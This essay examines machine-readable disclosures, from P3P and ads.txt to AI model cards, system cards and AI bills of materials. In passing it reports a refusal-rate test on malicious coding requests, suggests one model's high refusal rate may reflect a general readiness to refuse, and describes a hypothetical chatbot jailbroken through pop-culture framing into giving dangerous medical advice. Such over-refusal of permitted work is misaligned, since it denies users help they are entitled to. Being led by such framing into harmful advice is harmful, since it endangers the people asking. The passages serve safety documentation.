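# Machine-Readable AI Disclosures: Lessons from P3P, ads.txt and Privacy Labels

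## What a machine-readable disclosure is

A machine-readable disclosure is a statement about a product or practice in a fixed format that lets software find, parse and act on it. A schema defines the format by listing the fields a disclosure must contain, the values each field may take and what each value means. The idea has been tried on a large scale several times. Under P3P, the Platform for Privacy Preferences, websites in the early 2000s carried coded declarations of what their operators did with visitors' data, which a browser could compare with its user's preferences. Publishers place ads.txt files on their websites to list the companies that may sell the sites' advertising space. Privacy labels are short standard summaries in Apple's and Google's app stores in which developers state what data their apps collect.

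When a large AI developer releases a system, it usually publishes a system card, which describes what the system can do, how the developer tested it, its risks and its safeguards. Most system cards are long documents for people to read, but several proposals would turn all or part of them into structured records. The phrase "machine-readable" tends to blur three separate questions about such records: whether software can read them, whether they would be accurate, and whether anyone would use them.

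### Five properties under one name

*Defining Machine Readability for Usage Preferences and Policy Expression* (Vaughan, 2026) splits machine readability into five properties. Thom Vaughan works at the Common Crawl Foundation, a non-profit that collects copies of web pages and makes them public. The text is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the IETF, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The official copy (version 01, dated 24 July 2026) is one individual's submission, "not a product of any IETF working group", and expires on 25 January 2027. The definitions therefore have no official standing, but they are useful because each comes with a test.

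A disclosure is *parseable* if every program that follows the format's rules recovers the same structure from it. The test is whether a grammar or schema consistently determines if the disclosure is valid. Vaughan's example of a near miss is a terms-of-service document pasted whole into a JSON file. JSON is a common text format that stores data as named fields and their values. A program can parse the file, but it gets the terms as one long string of legal prose.

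A disclosure is *interpretable* if each of its terms has a published definition that software can identify. Vaughan contrasts a field called "may_train", whose meaning each reader has to guess, with "train-ai", a term from a vocabulary that an IETF working group is drafting. Two programs that read "train-ai" give it the same meaning because both rely on the same specification.

Vaughan treats these two as the core, since anyone can assess them from the file alone. The remaining properties depend on the file's surroundings. A disclosure is *discoverable* if a program can find it using only the address of the thing described and a general method. The robots.txt file, in which a site's operator lists the pages that crawlers may fetch, is discoverable because it is always at the same place on a site, unlike a terms page linked from the footer. A disclosure is *actionable* if a particular program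 can use it to make the decision it faces without human help. "Training forbidden" is actionable for a crawler that gathers training data, but not for one that builds a search index. "Use must be fair" isn't actionable for either, because no program can check fairness.

Vaughan calls a disclosure *verifiable* if a program can establish that it comes from a party entitled to make it and that nobody has altered it since. This property is the most likely to mislead, because it does not mean that anyone can confirm the contents. C2PA, a standard for attaching signed records of origin to images and other media, is the only mechanism in Vaughan's survey with cryptographic proof of this kind. Vaughan reports from C2PA's own materials that even this signature shows "who signed a claim, not whether the claim is true".

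Vaughan doesn't set a minimum number of the five properties that a disclosure must have to count as machine-readable, and warns that both publishers and readers can abuse this. A publisher can call a disclosure machine-readable just because it is parseable, which is usually the easiest property to provide. A reader who wants to ignore disclosures can insist on all five properties, which no deployed mechanism has.

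The draft also excludes the shortcut of having a language model read the prose. Vaughan objects that a model can give different answers to the same question, and that checking its answers takes the human reading it was supposed to replace. This objection is a good one when applied to crawlers, which face billions of pages, but weaker for someone comparing a dozen system cards, who can look up the passages that matter.

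### Valid, and still false

Suppose an industry had agreed on a schema with three fields, and an invented company, Norwell, placed this file at the agreed address for its customer-service assistant:

```
{
  "system": "Norwell Assist 2",
  "retains_user_prompts": false,
  "last_reviewed": "2026-09-01"
}
```

Norwell has published its file, which counts toward *adoption*, the share of those who should publish a disclosure that do. The file also has *validity*, meaning that it follows the rules of its format, with every field present and every value of the permitted type. But in March Norwell's engineers switched on logging to trace a fault and never switched it off, so the company now stores every conversation for ninety days. The file therefore fails on *accuracy*, which is whether what a disclosure says is true of the product. The error was unintentional, because the employee who maintains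 the file did not know about the logging.

It also fails on *use*, which is whether any person or program decides differently because of the disclosure. No customer's purchasing software checks for the file, and Norwell's customers would have signed the same contracts without it. The two failures reinforce each other, since people who ignore the file have no reason to find out that it is wrong. A digital signature would not have helped either, because it would only have proved that the false statement came from Norwell.

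Of these four measures, adoption and validity are much easier to assess than accuracy and use. A crawler can count how many companies publish a file, and a validator can quickly check each file's format. To measure accuracy, someone has to inspect the product, and to measure use, someone has to observe what readers (the people or programs that take in a disclosure and may act on it) do. A standard can therefore look successful on its adoption and validity figures alone.

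### Authorising and describing

How much inspection a disclosure needs depends on the kind of statement it contains. When a publisher lists a company in ads.txt as a seller of its advertising space, the listing itself gives the company permission to sell that space. This is an authorising statement, because it creates the fact it states. Norwell's claim about prompts is a descriptive statement, which can be false because the facts it describes do not depend on what the file contains.

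An authorising statement can still be forged or out of date, as when a publisher forgets to remove a seller it has dropped. But once a reader knows that the statement is current and comes from the right party, there is little left to check. Knowing the same about a descriptive statement tells the reader who is responsible if it is false, but not whether it is true. A promise has features of both. "We will delete prompts after thirty days" creates an obligation at once, but whether the company meets that obligation is a matter of fact.

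Vaughan does not draw this distinction, but it helps explain the draft, which mostly surveys mechanisms that carry permissions and reservations. Vaughan rates TDMRep as answering a crawler's question most cleanly. A rights holder sets a single value to 1 to reserve the right to mine a site's text and data. Vaughan credits TDMRep's narrowness, but it also helps that setting the value to 1 is the act of reserving, so there is no separate fact to misreport. For statements like that, a definition of "verifiable" limited to origin and integrity covers nearly everything a reader needs. It covers much less for another of Vaughan's examples, the statement that a work's copyright has expired in the United States. Vaughan notes that a program would have to verify this before acting on it, but proof of who made the statement would not show that the copyright had expired.

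P3P declarations and privacy labels are descriptive. System cards are also almost entirely descriptive, but they contain a few authorising statements, such as licence terms and lists of prohibited uses.

### From model cards to system cards

System cards grew out of the much shorter model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release each trained machine-learning model with a record of one or two pages. Researchers had recently found that commercial face-recognition systems made far more errors on some groups, including darker-skinned women. Such faults had become known only after release, when the people affected reported them. The proposed card had nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses,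 ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. One of the paper's two example cards covered a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. The card compared the first version, which did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", with the fifth, whose results were more even.

Mitchell and colleagues wanted people to be able to compare candidate models in this way before choosing one. They also wanted cards flexible enough to suit any kind of model, but acknowledged that this flexibility had a drawback. A card's accuracy, they wrote, "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", and they thought it unlikely that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading results. They did not design the cards for software to read, and *Metadata Representations for Queryable ML Model Zoos* (2022) objects that the question-and-answer layout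 is hard for machines to process and retrieve. Researchers have since proposed machine-readable versions, but *MetaGAI* (2026) reports that a study of many model cards found the sections on evaluation and limitations often missing or incomplete.

The system card came from Meta. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) proposed a document covering all of a system's components and how they interact. As Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explains, the same image classifier may help to flag harmful content in one product and recommend posts in another, so a card for the classifier alone leaves out most of what matters about either product. Meta's prototype explained how Instagram ranks the posts in a user's feed. The company foresaw that cards would go out of date as systems changed, and that adding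 or deleting a single word could make a simplified technical explanation wrong.

OpenAI and Anthropic now use the name "system card" for something far larger. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) is a PDF of more than 190 pages, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), puts another Anthropic card at 319 pages. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site publishes cards and addenda as web pages, and at least one, the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), is also a PDF. In *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat add Microsoft's "Transparency Notes" and Google's model cards to the list, and observe that all of these rely heavily on manually written content. A program can extract the text of a PDF or a web page, but without a schema it has no fixed rule for finding the number it needs among several hundred.

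People also struggle with the variety. In *AI System Disclosures* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the differences between developers' documents "frustrate meaningful comparison" and make it hard to tell whether a developer is obscuring information or does not have it. Its examples include two of Meta's model cards. The LLaMA card broke down the training data by source, with percentages, while the Llama 2 card described only a new mix of publicly available data.

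### One sentence as a record

In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes a test of how often the model refuses malicious requests when it works as a coding agent. Condensed to a sentence, the result is this:

> Claude Opus 5 refused 89.00% of malicious coding requests (61 prompts, ten runs each) when tested without the additional safeguards that may be present at deployment.

In an invented schema, the same sentence might become:

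```
{
  "system": "Claude Opus 5",
  "evaluation": "malicious coding requests",
  "evaluation_version": null,
  "metric": "refusal_rate",
  "value": 0.8900,
  "prompts": 61,
  "runs_per_prompt": 10,
  "deployment_safeguards": false,
  "evaluator": "developer"
}
```

Given matching records for other models, a program could compare 89.42% for Claude Opus 4.8, 90.25% for Claude Mythos 5 and 92.37% for Claude Sonnet 5, and do the same for every developer who ran the same test. A machine-readable record also makes gaps easier to see. Anthropic notes that its scores for older models differ from those in earlier cards because it has updated the test, but its description of the test gives no version number. That omission is easy to miss in prose, but in the record it would appear as an empty field, and software comparing this year's figure with last year's could be set to stop when it finds one.

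Software can also check the arithmetic. Sixty-one prompts at ten runs each make 610 attempts, and no whole number of refusals out of 610 gives 89.00%: 543 refusals would be 89.02%, and 542 would be 88.85%. Anthropic may have discarded some failed runs or averaged in another way, and the difference is far too small to matter for safety. But a program would flag the discrepancy, which few people reading page 69 of a PDF would notice.

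Machine-readable disclosures would also make corrections easier to pass on. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) records that the benchmark name "OSWorld" was changed to "OSWorld-Verified" throughout, and one score from 70.7% to 70.6%. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) corrects the setting used for a best result from "max effort" to "high effort". Anyone who had already copied the old details would learn of these corrections only by coming across the changelog. If the details were in a dated record at a fixed address, software could detect the change automatically.

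The record first loses detail from the sentence's last clause, reducing "safeguards that may be present at deployment" to the word "false". A reader who sorts records by refusal rate could conclude that the finished product complies with one malicious request in nine, when Anthropic tested the model without some of its possible protections. Sorting by refusal rate also puts Claude Sonnet 5 first, but part of its apparent caution may be a general readiness to refuse. In the other half of the same test, which used sensitive but permitted requests, Sonnet 5 helped with 91.55% and Opus 5 with 99.82%. Unless a shared definition settles whether a half-answered request counts as a refusal, two developers can also fill in "refusal_rate" honestly and mean different things, so software could parse the record but readers couldn't be sure how to interpret it.

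A coding benchmark in the same card, FrontierBench v0.1, shows how many fields a single score may need. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 scored 43.3% in tests run by Harbor and 44.4% in Anthropic's own tests, which used a different harness (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it through the tasks). The choice of result affects comparisons with competitors, since Opus 5 leads OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.9 points in Harbor's figures and by 6.9 in Anthropic's. A score can also reflect more than one model. In 26% of Claude Fable 5's trials, safety filters blocked some of the model's calls and the older Opus 4.8 took over. A schema could record all of this if its designers thought to include fields for the evaluator, the harness, the effort setting and the fallback model.

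## The case for structured AI disclosures

Designing such a schema takes work, and developers would have to fill it in for every release. People who want structured system cards think the effort would pay off, because readers would then choose and monitor AI systems better. Their argument mostly runs like this:

1. Readers cannot compare cards written as prose.
2. A shared schema makes omissions visible.
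3. Software can check a structured record at the moment someone buys or deploys a system.
4. Developers can update structured records with each release.
5. Therefore structured cards will improve decisions about AI systems.

The claim about prose is empirical, and anyone can test it by collecting some cards and trying to compare them. The claim about omissions is partly true by definition, as with the empty version field in the Claude Opus 5 record, but whether developers leave honest blanks or put in filler is an empirical question. The claims about checking and updating concern only what is possible, so a working demonstration would establish them. The conclusion also requires that buyers run the checks, that developers make the updates, and that the contents are true. These are empirical assumptions too, and the proposals largely take them for granted.

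### How hard prose cards are to compare

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and counted 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 headings, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and licence information under eight.

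Model cards have inconsistent headings, and much of the information is missing altogether. Mehraj, Cao and colleagues, in *AI Model Cards* (2025), read 90 cards for popular models from four repositories. Only 39 covered training data, 38 stated limitations and eight discussed privacy, while five were practically empty.

Language models have made differences in headings a much smaller problem. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes a tool that rearranged 48 Hugging Face cards into one template. It lost little text, put passages in the right sections and rarely invented anything. Its results were also stable from run to run, which answers part of Vaughan's objection to having language models read the prose. Mamirov and colleagues' software, which searches public sources and has three language models grade what it finds, covered 50 models for under $3. So the claim that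 readers cannot compare prose cards is too strong. But rearranging the text can't supply missing information or make developers measure the same things, and those problems still prevent comparison.

### AI Cards

Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues (2024), in *AI Cards*, started from the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Such documentation is long and partly confidential, and a provider often needs information from its suppliers to complete it. They proposed a summary sheet for people, with a matching file for software. Each card describes one intended use of a system, because the same system can carry different risks in different settings. A header gives the card's version, date, language, publisher and contact, and links to the machine-readable file. Nine sections follow:

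| Section | Contents |
|---|---|
| General information | Version, provider, developer, main AI techniques |
| Intended use | Domain, purpose, AI capability, deployer, people subject to the system |
| Key components | Models, datasets and other software, with links to their documentation |
| Data processing | Whether the system handles personal data, and of what kind |
| Human involvement | Who takes part, whether they know about the AI, whether they can challenge or reverse its output |
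| Risk profile | Likelihood, severity and remaining risk, with the types of safeguard applied |
| Quality | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and other measured qualities |
| Pre-determined changes | Planned changes, their frequency and their likely effects |
| Regulations and certification | Laws, standards and codes of conduct that the system or provider follows |

Their example is Proctify, an illustrative tool that watches students' faces by webcam during online exams and alerts a human instructor to suspicious behaviour. Put together from their description, its intended-use section would look roughly like this:

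```
domain:         education
purpose:        detect suspicious behaviour in online exams
AI capability:  analysis of facial behaviour on video
AI deployer:    institution holding the exam
AI subject:     student sitting the exam
```

Proctify may be less accurate for students with darker skin, and it raises more false alarms for students who wear glasses. Instructors may also trust its alarms too much. The human-readable sheet condenses these risks into a summary, while the machine-readable file has room for each risk and the measures against it.

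That file uses RDF, a web standard that breaks information into three-part statements such as "Proctify, has component, SusBehavedModel". A shared vocabulary defines the terms, so a program can run the same query on cards from many providers. For example, a regulator could list every system that has no safeguard against discrimination. A provider that replaced a safeguard that had stopped working could update its entry without rewriting the whole document. Software could also check a card against formal rules and suggest which legal risk category the system falls into.

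The only test Golpayegani and colleagues report is a survey of 23 master's students, some of whom already held senior jobs. After a presentation, the students gave the cards an average usability score of 66.30 out of 100. They generally thought the machine-readable version would be useful for automated tools and for the EU's register of AI systems, but four saw no value in the cards for communicating with the public. Suggested additions included the system's limitations, which have no section of their own on the card, and details of its tests. The survey recorded what students expected of the cards and did not ask them to use the cards to choose between two systems. A second round, with policymakers and people from industry, was under way when the paper appeared.

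### A changelog for hazards

The proposal from Sidhpurwala and colleagues borrows from how software companies handle security flaws. A publicly known flaw usually gets a CVE identifier, a number that everyone uses for it, so release notes can state which CVEs a new version fixes. Anyone running an older version can look up which known flaws affect it. AI developers have no equivalent for safety problems, such as a method of getting a chatbot to give dangerous advice. Sidhpurwala and colleagues complain that few system cards include a running record of failures and fixes.

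Their "Hazard-Aware System Card" has three essential parts. A *system blueprint* sets out the architecture, the exact model versions, the origins of the data and the intended scope. A *hazard analysis* lists the potential harms found before release, the probability of each and the safeguards against it. An *incident and remediation* section lists the security flaws and safety hazards fixed in the current version. Developers may add details such as the hosting platform or the open-source components. Each hazard gets an identifier with the letters ASH (for "AI Safety Hazard"), a year and a number. Since no central body exists to issue these, each developer would assign its own. Sidhpurwala and colleagues admit that this could produce overlapping numbers and confusion, but prefer it to having no identifiers.

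They illustrate the card with an invented health chatbot. Users discover that they can get dangerous medical advice by framing their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The developer logs the hazard, makes a separate safety-checking model more sensitive to such questions and adds an instruction to the chatbot's system prompt. It then publishes a new version of the card, with a changelog entry that in condensed form reads:

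```
version:    1.3
published:  2025-07-23
change:     minor (safety enhancement)
hazard:     ASH-2025-0142 (bypass via pop-culture framing)
summary:    stronger safeguards against false medical advice
affected:   hazard log, medical-query check, system prompt
report:     internal link
```

The entry for version 1.2 records only a speed improvement, so a customer can quickly see which update matters for safety. But the incident report is behind an internal link, so outsiders cannot check the account of what happened. The changelog also skips version 1.1, going straight from 1.0 to 1.2, which a program could easily flag.

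Sidhpurwala and colleagues want software to produce most of the card whenever a developer builds or deploys a new version. The software would take the model version and test results from the developer's model registry, the safeguard settings from configuration files and the open hazards from the issue tracker. It would then check the record against a schema, sign it and create a readable copy for people. This is the strongest part of their case, because it could improve accuracy as well as convenience. For example, a card generated from Norwell's actual settings would probably have included the logging change at the next release. The benefit is limited to facts that the developer's systems already record correctly, which excludes most judgements about risk.

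A company that reads these cards could set up a "release gate", a rule that blocks deployment if a card lacks a security contact, lists a hazard without a mitigation status or shows an older version of a safeguard than it did before. The gate can confirm that a hazard has a mitigation status, but not that the mitigation works. Purchasing staff could use the same card to answer the questions they normally ask suppliers.

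Sidhpurwala and colleagues compare the worry that such cards would help attackers to early criticism of open-source software. They say critics expected published code to help attackers, but openness led people to find more flaws and fix them faster. They propose publishing designs, test methods and general hazards, and sharing the exact prompts that defeat a safeguard only with trusted parties.

They have built a sample schema and a script that combines data with a template to make a web page. This shows that software can generate a card, but they do not report a trial in which a buyer or an engineer used one to make a decision.

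### Building on existing cards

Mamirov and colleagues argue against inventing another standard. A new format would have to compete with the model cards, system cards, datasheets for datasets and regulators' templates that developers already face. It would probably spread slowly and work badly with existing tools. It would also ignore the fields that current cards share. They considered the other options no better, because urging developers to write better cards would leave the inconsistent definitions in place, and a single worldwide regulation would take too long or settle on the weakest acceptable rules.

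They recommend that developers keep their existing cards as PDFs and web pages and publish a core of 20 to 30 fields alongside them as JSON. These fields would include the intended use, the exact names of benchmarks, the types of training data and the known risks. This would require less from developers than the other two proposals, so it is easier to believe that they would do it. But the core may be hard to keep small. The scoring framework that Mamirov and colleagues built on this idea has 23 subsections according to their text, but their table lists 36.

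They used 50 models to test the scoring software, which graded information as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. They did not ask any developer to fill in the schema, and they do not report comparing the software's grades with human ones.

### SPDX and CycloneDX

Two widely used formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from the security non-profit OWASP, now cover AI and can already hold some of this information. Both are formats for a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. Companies use these lists to check licences and to find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects them.

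*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how a volunteer group extended SPDX. The group considered 103 candidate fields, and 36 went into SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024. The AI profile has fields for a model's type, training, performance metrics, energy use, limitations and safety-risk assessment. The dataset profile's fields include how the data was collected, its known biases and whether it contains sensitive personal information. Because the group put adoption ahead of completeness, it required only five fields for a model and six for a dataset.

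CycloneDX puts a model card inside the bill of materials. According to HexDocs' *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.ModelCard*, documentation for a programming library, the card's main parts are model parameters, quantitative analysis and considerations, and its design derives from a Google toolkit for model cards. Under the rules in MetaCPAN's *SBOM::CycloneDX::Component::ModelCard*, only a component of the type "machine-learning-model" may carry one. The card therefore suits a single model better than a whole system, whose safeguards may lie outside any model. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compared CycloneDX and SPDX with a framework for checking the security of AI models. SPDX 3.0 matched the framework well on identity, licensing and benchmark summaries, while CycloneDX 1.6 had few matching fields as of October 2025.

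SPDX's AI fields have had more testing than the other proposals. Rajbahadur and colleagues found that the fields could hold all 46 requirements they drew from eight studies of compliance, risk and supply chains. The ten practitioners they interviewed asked for little that the fields did not cover. At a large multinational software company, a team found that the fields could supply everything on the company's internal ethics and legal checklists, and 60% of the fields in its existing model cards. For models from outside the company, automatic tools could fill in 40% of the fields. The format has room for the information, but someone still has to supply much of it by hand. One interviewee, an engineer at a start-up, said "we usually deprioritize documentation", so that work may not get done.

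### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

The SPDX project acknowledged in *Implementing an AI BOM* (2024) that adoption had been slow and that many AI bills of materials were incomplete or inaccurate. *AIBoMGen* (2026) still describes adoption as limited, and points to low awareness, immature tools, the work of keeping records current and confusion over having two standards. In July 2026 Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, in *AIGen*, called tools for producing SPDX's AI records scarce and introduced their own. They tried it on eight open-source projects and rated 91% of the 124 fields it produced perfect or good. It did best on facts it could copy from a database, such as training settings. Describing limitations was harder, because the code and documentation often did not contain the necessary information.

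The largest set of such records comes from a study. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models*, used an OWASP tool to generate CycloneDX records for 97,940 models. Because researchers generated the records, the count doesn't measure how many developers publish them, but the contents show what happens when software fills in a schema from existing documentation. The average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100, and the highest was 68.7. Every record had all the required fields, which mostly describe the file itself, such as its format and serial number. Nearly every record also had a model description, but only 211 descriptions, or 0.22%, went beyond placeholder text. A safety-risk assessment appeared in 9.76% of records.

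These figures support the claim that a schema exposes omissions, provided that someone checks what the fields contain and not just whether they are filled. They also show that an empty field can mislead. The intended-use field was empty in all 97,940 records, yet Mehraj and colleagues found information on intended use in 69 of their 90 cards. Their sample favoured popular models, but that can hardly explain why the field was always empty. The tool probably failed to carry the information over, and a reader who saw only the record would wrongly blame the developer.

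Governments have begun to encourage these records without requiring them. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of minimum contents for an AI bill of materials, aimed mainly at helping organisations track security weaknesses. Its seven groups of fields cover the record itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. If a producer gives no version number for a system or model, the group recommends that whoever compiles the record write that it is unknown rather than leave an ambiguous blank.

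## The case against, and the position in between

A producer could fill in every field on the G7's list with false answers and still have a complete record. Privacy advocates made a similar complaint about P3P in 1999 and 2000, and added that industry was offering it in place of a privacy law. Legal scholars have since argued that people rarely act on disclosures of any kind. A newer objection is that a special format may add little if language models can already read ordinary prose.

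### Cheap to claim, costly to check

An employee of Norwell, the hypothetical company that forgot about its logging, can write in a few seconds that its assistant does not retain prompts. An outsider would need access to the company's servers, or an insider willing to talk, to find out that it does. A fixed format makes such claims easier to write and copy, but checking them takes as much work as before.

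*Pretty Poor Privacy* (2000), a joint report by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the privacy company Junkbusters, raised this objection to P3P. P3P's own draft specification acknowledged that the standard could inform users of a site's policy but could not make the site follow it. *P3P and Privacy* (2000), by two supporters of the standard, Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner and the Center for Democracy and Technology, conceded that no technology can stop a company from saying one thing and doing another.

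They replied that a common format would still help regulators, who could search P3P statements for companies whose stated practices fell below a legal standard. A definite claim is also easier to hold against the company that made it. "retains_user_prompts: false" must be either true or false, while "We take great care with your conversations" is almost impossible to disprove. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had already brought cases against companies that broke their posted privacy policies. But searching P3P statements catches only companies that admit to poor practices, so it would miss Norwell.

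Whether a definite claim deters lying depends on what happens to those who lie. If a false entry would bring a developer $1 million in extra profit and getting caught would cost it $20 million, lying would be profitable on average whenever the chance of getting caught was below 5%. A clear schema may raise that chance, because a customer or whistleblower can point to the exact field that is wrong, but someone still has to investigate. Lorrie Cranor, the computer scientist who led P3P's development, notes in *Necessary But Not Sufficient* (2012) that the FTC lacked the staff to act on every complaint.

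### Disclosure in place of law

P3P grew out of PICS, a system for labelling web pages, mainly by their suitability for children. According to Cranor (2002), in *The Role of Privacy Advocates and Data Protection Authorities*, the developers of PICS launched it mainly as an alternative to legislation such as the US Communications Decency Act. Privacy advocates therefore had some reason to be suspicious when companies backed a similar system for privacy.

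In September 1999 Jason Catlett, the founder of Junkbusters, published an open letter to P3P's developers. Roger Clarke's *P3P Re-visited* (2001) summarises the letter's argument. Catlett thought direct marketers were using P3P to turn privacy from a human right into a consumer preference, and to distract attention from laws with enforcement and redress. Catlett called P3P the "Pretext for Privacy Procrastination". Clarke had joined the P3P working group and had been optimistic in 1998, but by 2001 agreed with the critics.

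EPIC and Junkbusters developed the argument the following year. They pointed out that organisations opposed to privacy legislation had helped to fund P3P, and that P3P set no minimum standard, so a site could declare very intrusive practices and still comply. In their example, Joe sets his browser to withhold his home address unless he is buying something for delivery. A popular news site demands the address anyway, and so do its competitors, so Joe has to give up either his address or the news, whereas a law could have forbidden the demand. EPIC and Junkbusters expected few websites to adopt P3P, but thought it would probably delay better protections.

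Supporters answered that they had always meant P3P to work alongside the law. Ann Cavoukian, Ontario's privacy commissioner, replied to Catlett within weeks in *Response to Jason Catlett's open letter on P3P* (1999). She agreed that lobbyists had probably oversold P3P and that privacy rules were late, but blamed wider social, political and economic forces for much of the delay. Her office was campaigning for a Canadian privacy law covering private companies. The joint paper of 2000 said that P3P "needs a regulatory or policy context" and that nobody should use it to argue against regulation. That August the privacy commissioners of Zurich and five German states called P3P useful but not sufficient. They wanted Germany to adopt it quickly to supplement its existing privacy law.

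P3P's supporters, however sincere, could not control how others used it. *Programmed Privacy Promises* (McGeveran, 2001) cites newspaper reports that Microsoft was promoting P3P to help prevent new web privacy laws, and that computer-industry lobbyists were arguing that it made such laws unnecessary. Simson Garfinkel put it more bluntly in Salon (2000): "P3P isn't technology, it's politics."

This is good evidence that companies tried to use P3P to prevent legislation, but much weaker evidence that they succeeded. By Cranor's account, industry had largely lost interest in P3P by 2002, yet the United States still had no comprehensive data protection law ten years later. For most of that time, something other than P3P must have prevented one.

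McGeveran thought market and law could work together. He wanted people to use P3P to compare websites, with contract law governing the bargains they made and lawmakers supervising the market. Structured system cards could supplement regulation or be used to argue against it. The AI Cards proposal supplements regulation because it builds on documents that EU law already requires. A developer that cited its structured card as a reason not to require outside testing would be doing what Catlett feared.

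### Whether people act on disclosures

Weil, Graham and Fung observe in *Targeting Transparency* (2013) that governments often require disclosure when they find rules, taxes or subsidies impractical. For example, a 2010 US law requires calorie counts on menus to help reduce obesity. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think this approach has failed almost everywhere. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), a summary of their book of the same name, Ben-Shahar writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

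In a 2011 law-review article, Ben-Shahar and Schneider traced the failures of mandated disclosure to the politics behind disclosure laws, the incentives of the companies that must comply and, above all, people's limited ability to use the information they receive. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), they advise policymakers to decide which problems need regulation and then work out what kind would help.

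In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung, Graham and Weil are less pessimistic. They examined 18 disclosure policies, on subjects such as company finances, nutrition and school performance, and also found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for. But they concluded that disclosure can work if it is accurate, if the rules keep ahead of companies looking for loopholes, and if it meets the needs of ordinary people.

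According to their Transparency Policy Project, a successful policy gives people new information that changes what they buy or how they vote. Companies or politicians then notice and change their own behaviour to compete. Both steps usually depend on the information becoming part of everyday routines. If the purchasing departments of several large companies rejected any AI system that stores prompts for more than thirty days, a developer that stores them for ninety would have a reason to change. A person asking a free chatbot for a recipe has no such routine, and the developer learns nothing from a disclosure that this person ignores.

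The project also lists a lack of real choice among the obstacles. Karen Coyle, a critic of P3P, had made this point in *A Response to "P3P and Privacy"* (2000), against the claim that better-informed people would seek out more private websites. She argued that someone who wants to read the *New York Times* but dislikes its privacy policy gains nothing by reading another newspaper. AI buyers face the same problem when only one system can do what they need, but they could still use a record of its weaknesses to decide what safeguards to add or which tasks not to give it.

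Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism mainly concerns disclosures that people have to read, and machine-readable ones could spare them that work. Cranor estimates that a person would need 244 hours a year to read each visited website's privacy policy once, whereas a browser could check the policies in the background. But someone has to tell the browser what to look for. EPIC and Junkbusters predicted that careful users would choose strict settings, face endless warnings and give up. They also expected browser makers, which earned money from advertising and data collection, to set weak defaults. This problem is less serious for companies buying AI systems, since they can assign an employee to choose the settings and deal with the warnings.

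### Language models can read the prose

Language models can already rearrange prose cards into a common template, so developers could keep writing them as they do now. Nobody would have to negotiate a schema or persuade developers to fill it in.

The best reply is that a schema settles what a claim means before anyone makes it. If a writer never decided what a phrase covered, even a perfect reader cannot work it out. P3P's designers ran into this problem with the phrase "personally identifiable data". A name clearly qualifies, but an IP address (the number that identifies a device on the internet) is a less clear case. As Cranor recounted in 2002, the working group argued over whether data should count if it could identify someone only in theory, or if the police could trace it to a person but the website could not. The group eventually chose the term "identified data", meaning data that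 the collector could reasonably use to identify an individual.

Without such a definition, the sentence "we collect no personal information" on a company's website could mean any of these things. A language model can list the possible meanings or guess the most likely one, but it cannot determine which one the company intended. The same problem arises when a system card includes the sentence "we tested the model extensively for cyber risks" without naming the tests or specifying whether the safeguards were on.

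Ontario's commissioner and the Center for Democracy and Technology went further and said that a P3P statement "cannot use difficult to understand or unclear language". This is too strong, because the word "reasonably" in the definition of identified data leaves much open to dispute. Companies can also misread a definition. Many commercial websites, for example, chose a P3P value that the designers had meant for government agencies required by law to keep historical records.

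Standard headings alone are not enough either. Cranor describes a "layered" privacy notice, a one-page summary with standard headings designed by a law firm's policy centre. Companies could choose what to put under each heading and which terms to use. When Cranor and colleagues tested the notices, participants did not know where to look for particular facts, and could not tell when the summary had left something out and they needed to open the full policy.

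Shared definitions therefore matter more than the file format. If developers agreed on what "refusal rate" meant and used the term consistently in their PDFs, a language model could extract most of what a structured record would contain. A record would still have the smaller advantages of showing empty fields more clearly and giving every program the same answer.

### Necessary but not sufficient

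Cranor accepts much of the case against P3P. She wrote in 2012 that it had become "a useless standard" because nobody outside the companies enforced the accuracy of their policies. In her view, standard formats may still be necessary to replace impenetrable privacy policies, but they will fail unless people also have usable ways to make choices and someone holds companies to what they say.

Cranor argues that companies will not adopt a format widely unless they gain something by it, such as better treatment by browsers, search engines or app stores. That gain also gives them a reason to lie. Both effects appeared with P3P when Internet Explorer blocked some cookies based on sites' P3P statements, and many sites posted false or meaningless ones to avoid the blocking. Governments could instead require the format or give companies that use it some legal protection. Cranor also wants the law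 to guarantee a basic level of privacy, with standard notices helping people choose among options above that level.

In 1997 Cranor wrote about privacy icons, machine-readable labels and browsers that would send users' preferences to websites. Fifteen years later people were proposing much the same things as though they were new. Companies had repeatedly launched initiatives under pressure from regulators and lost interest when the pressure eased. She therefore wants to be sure incentives and enforcement will be in place before anyone goes far with another format.

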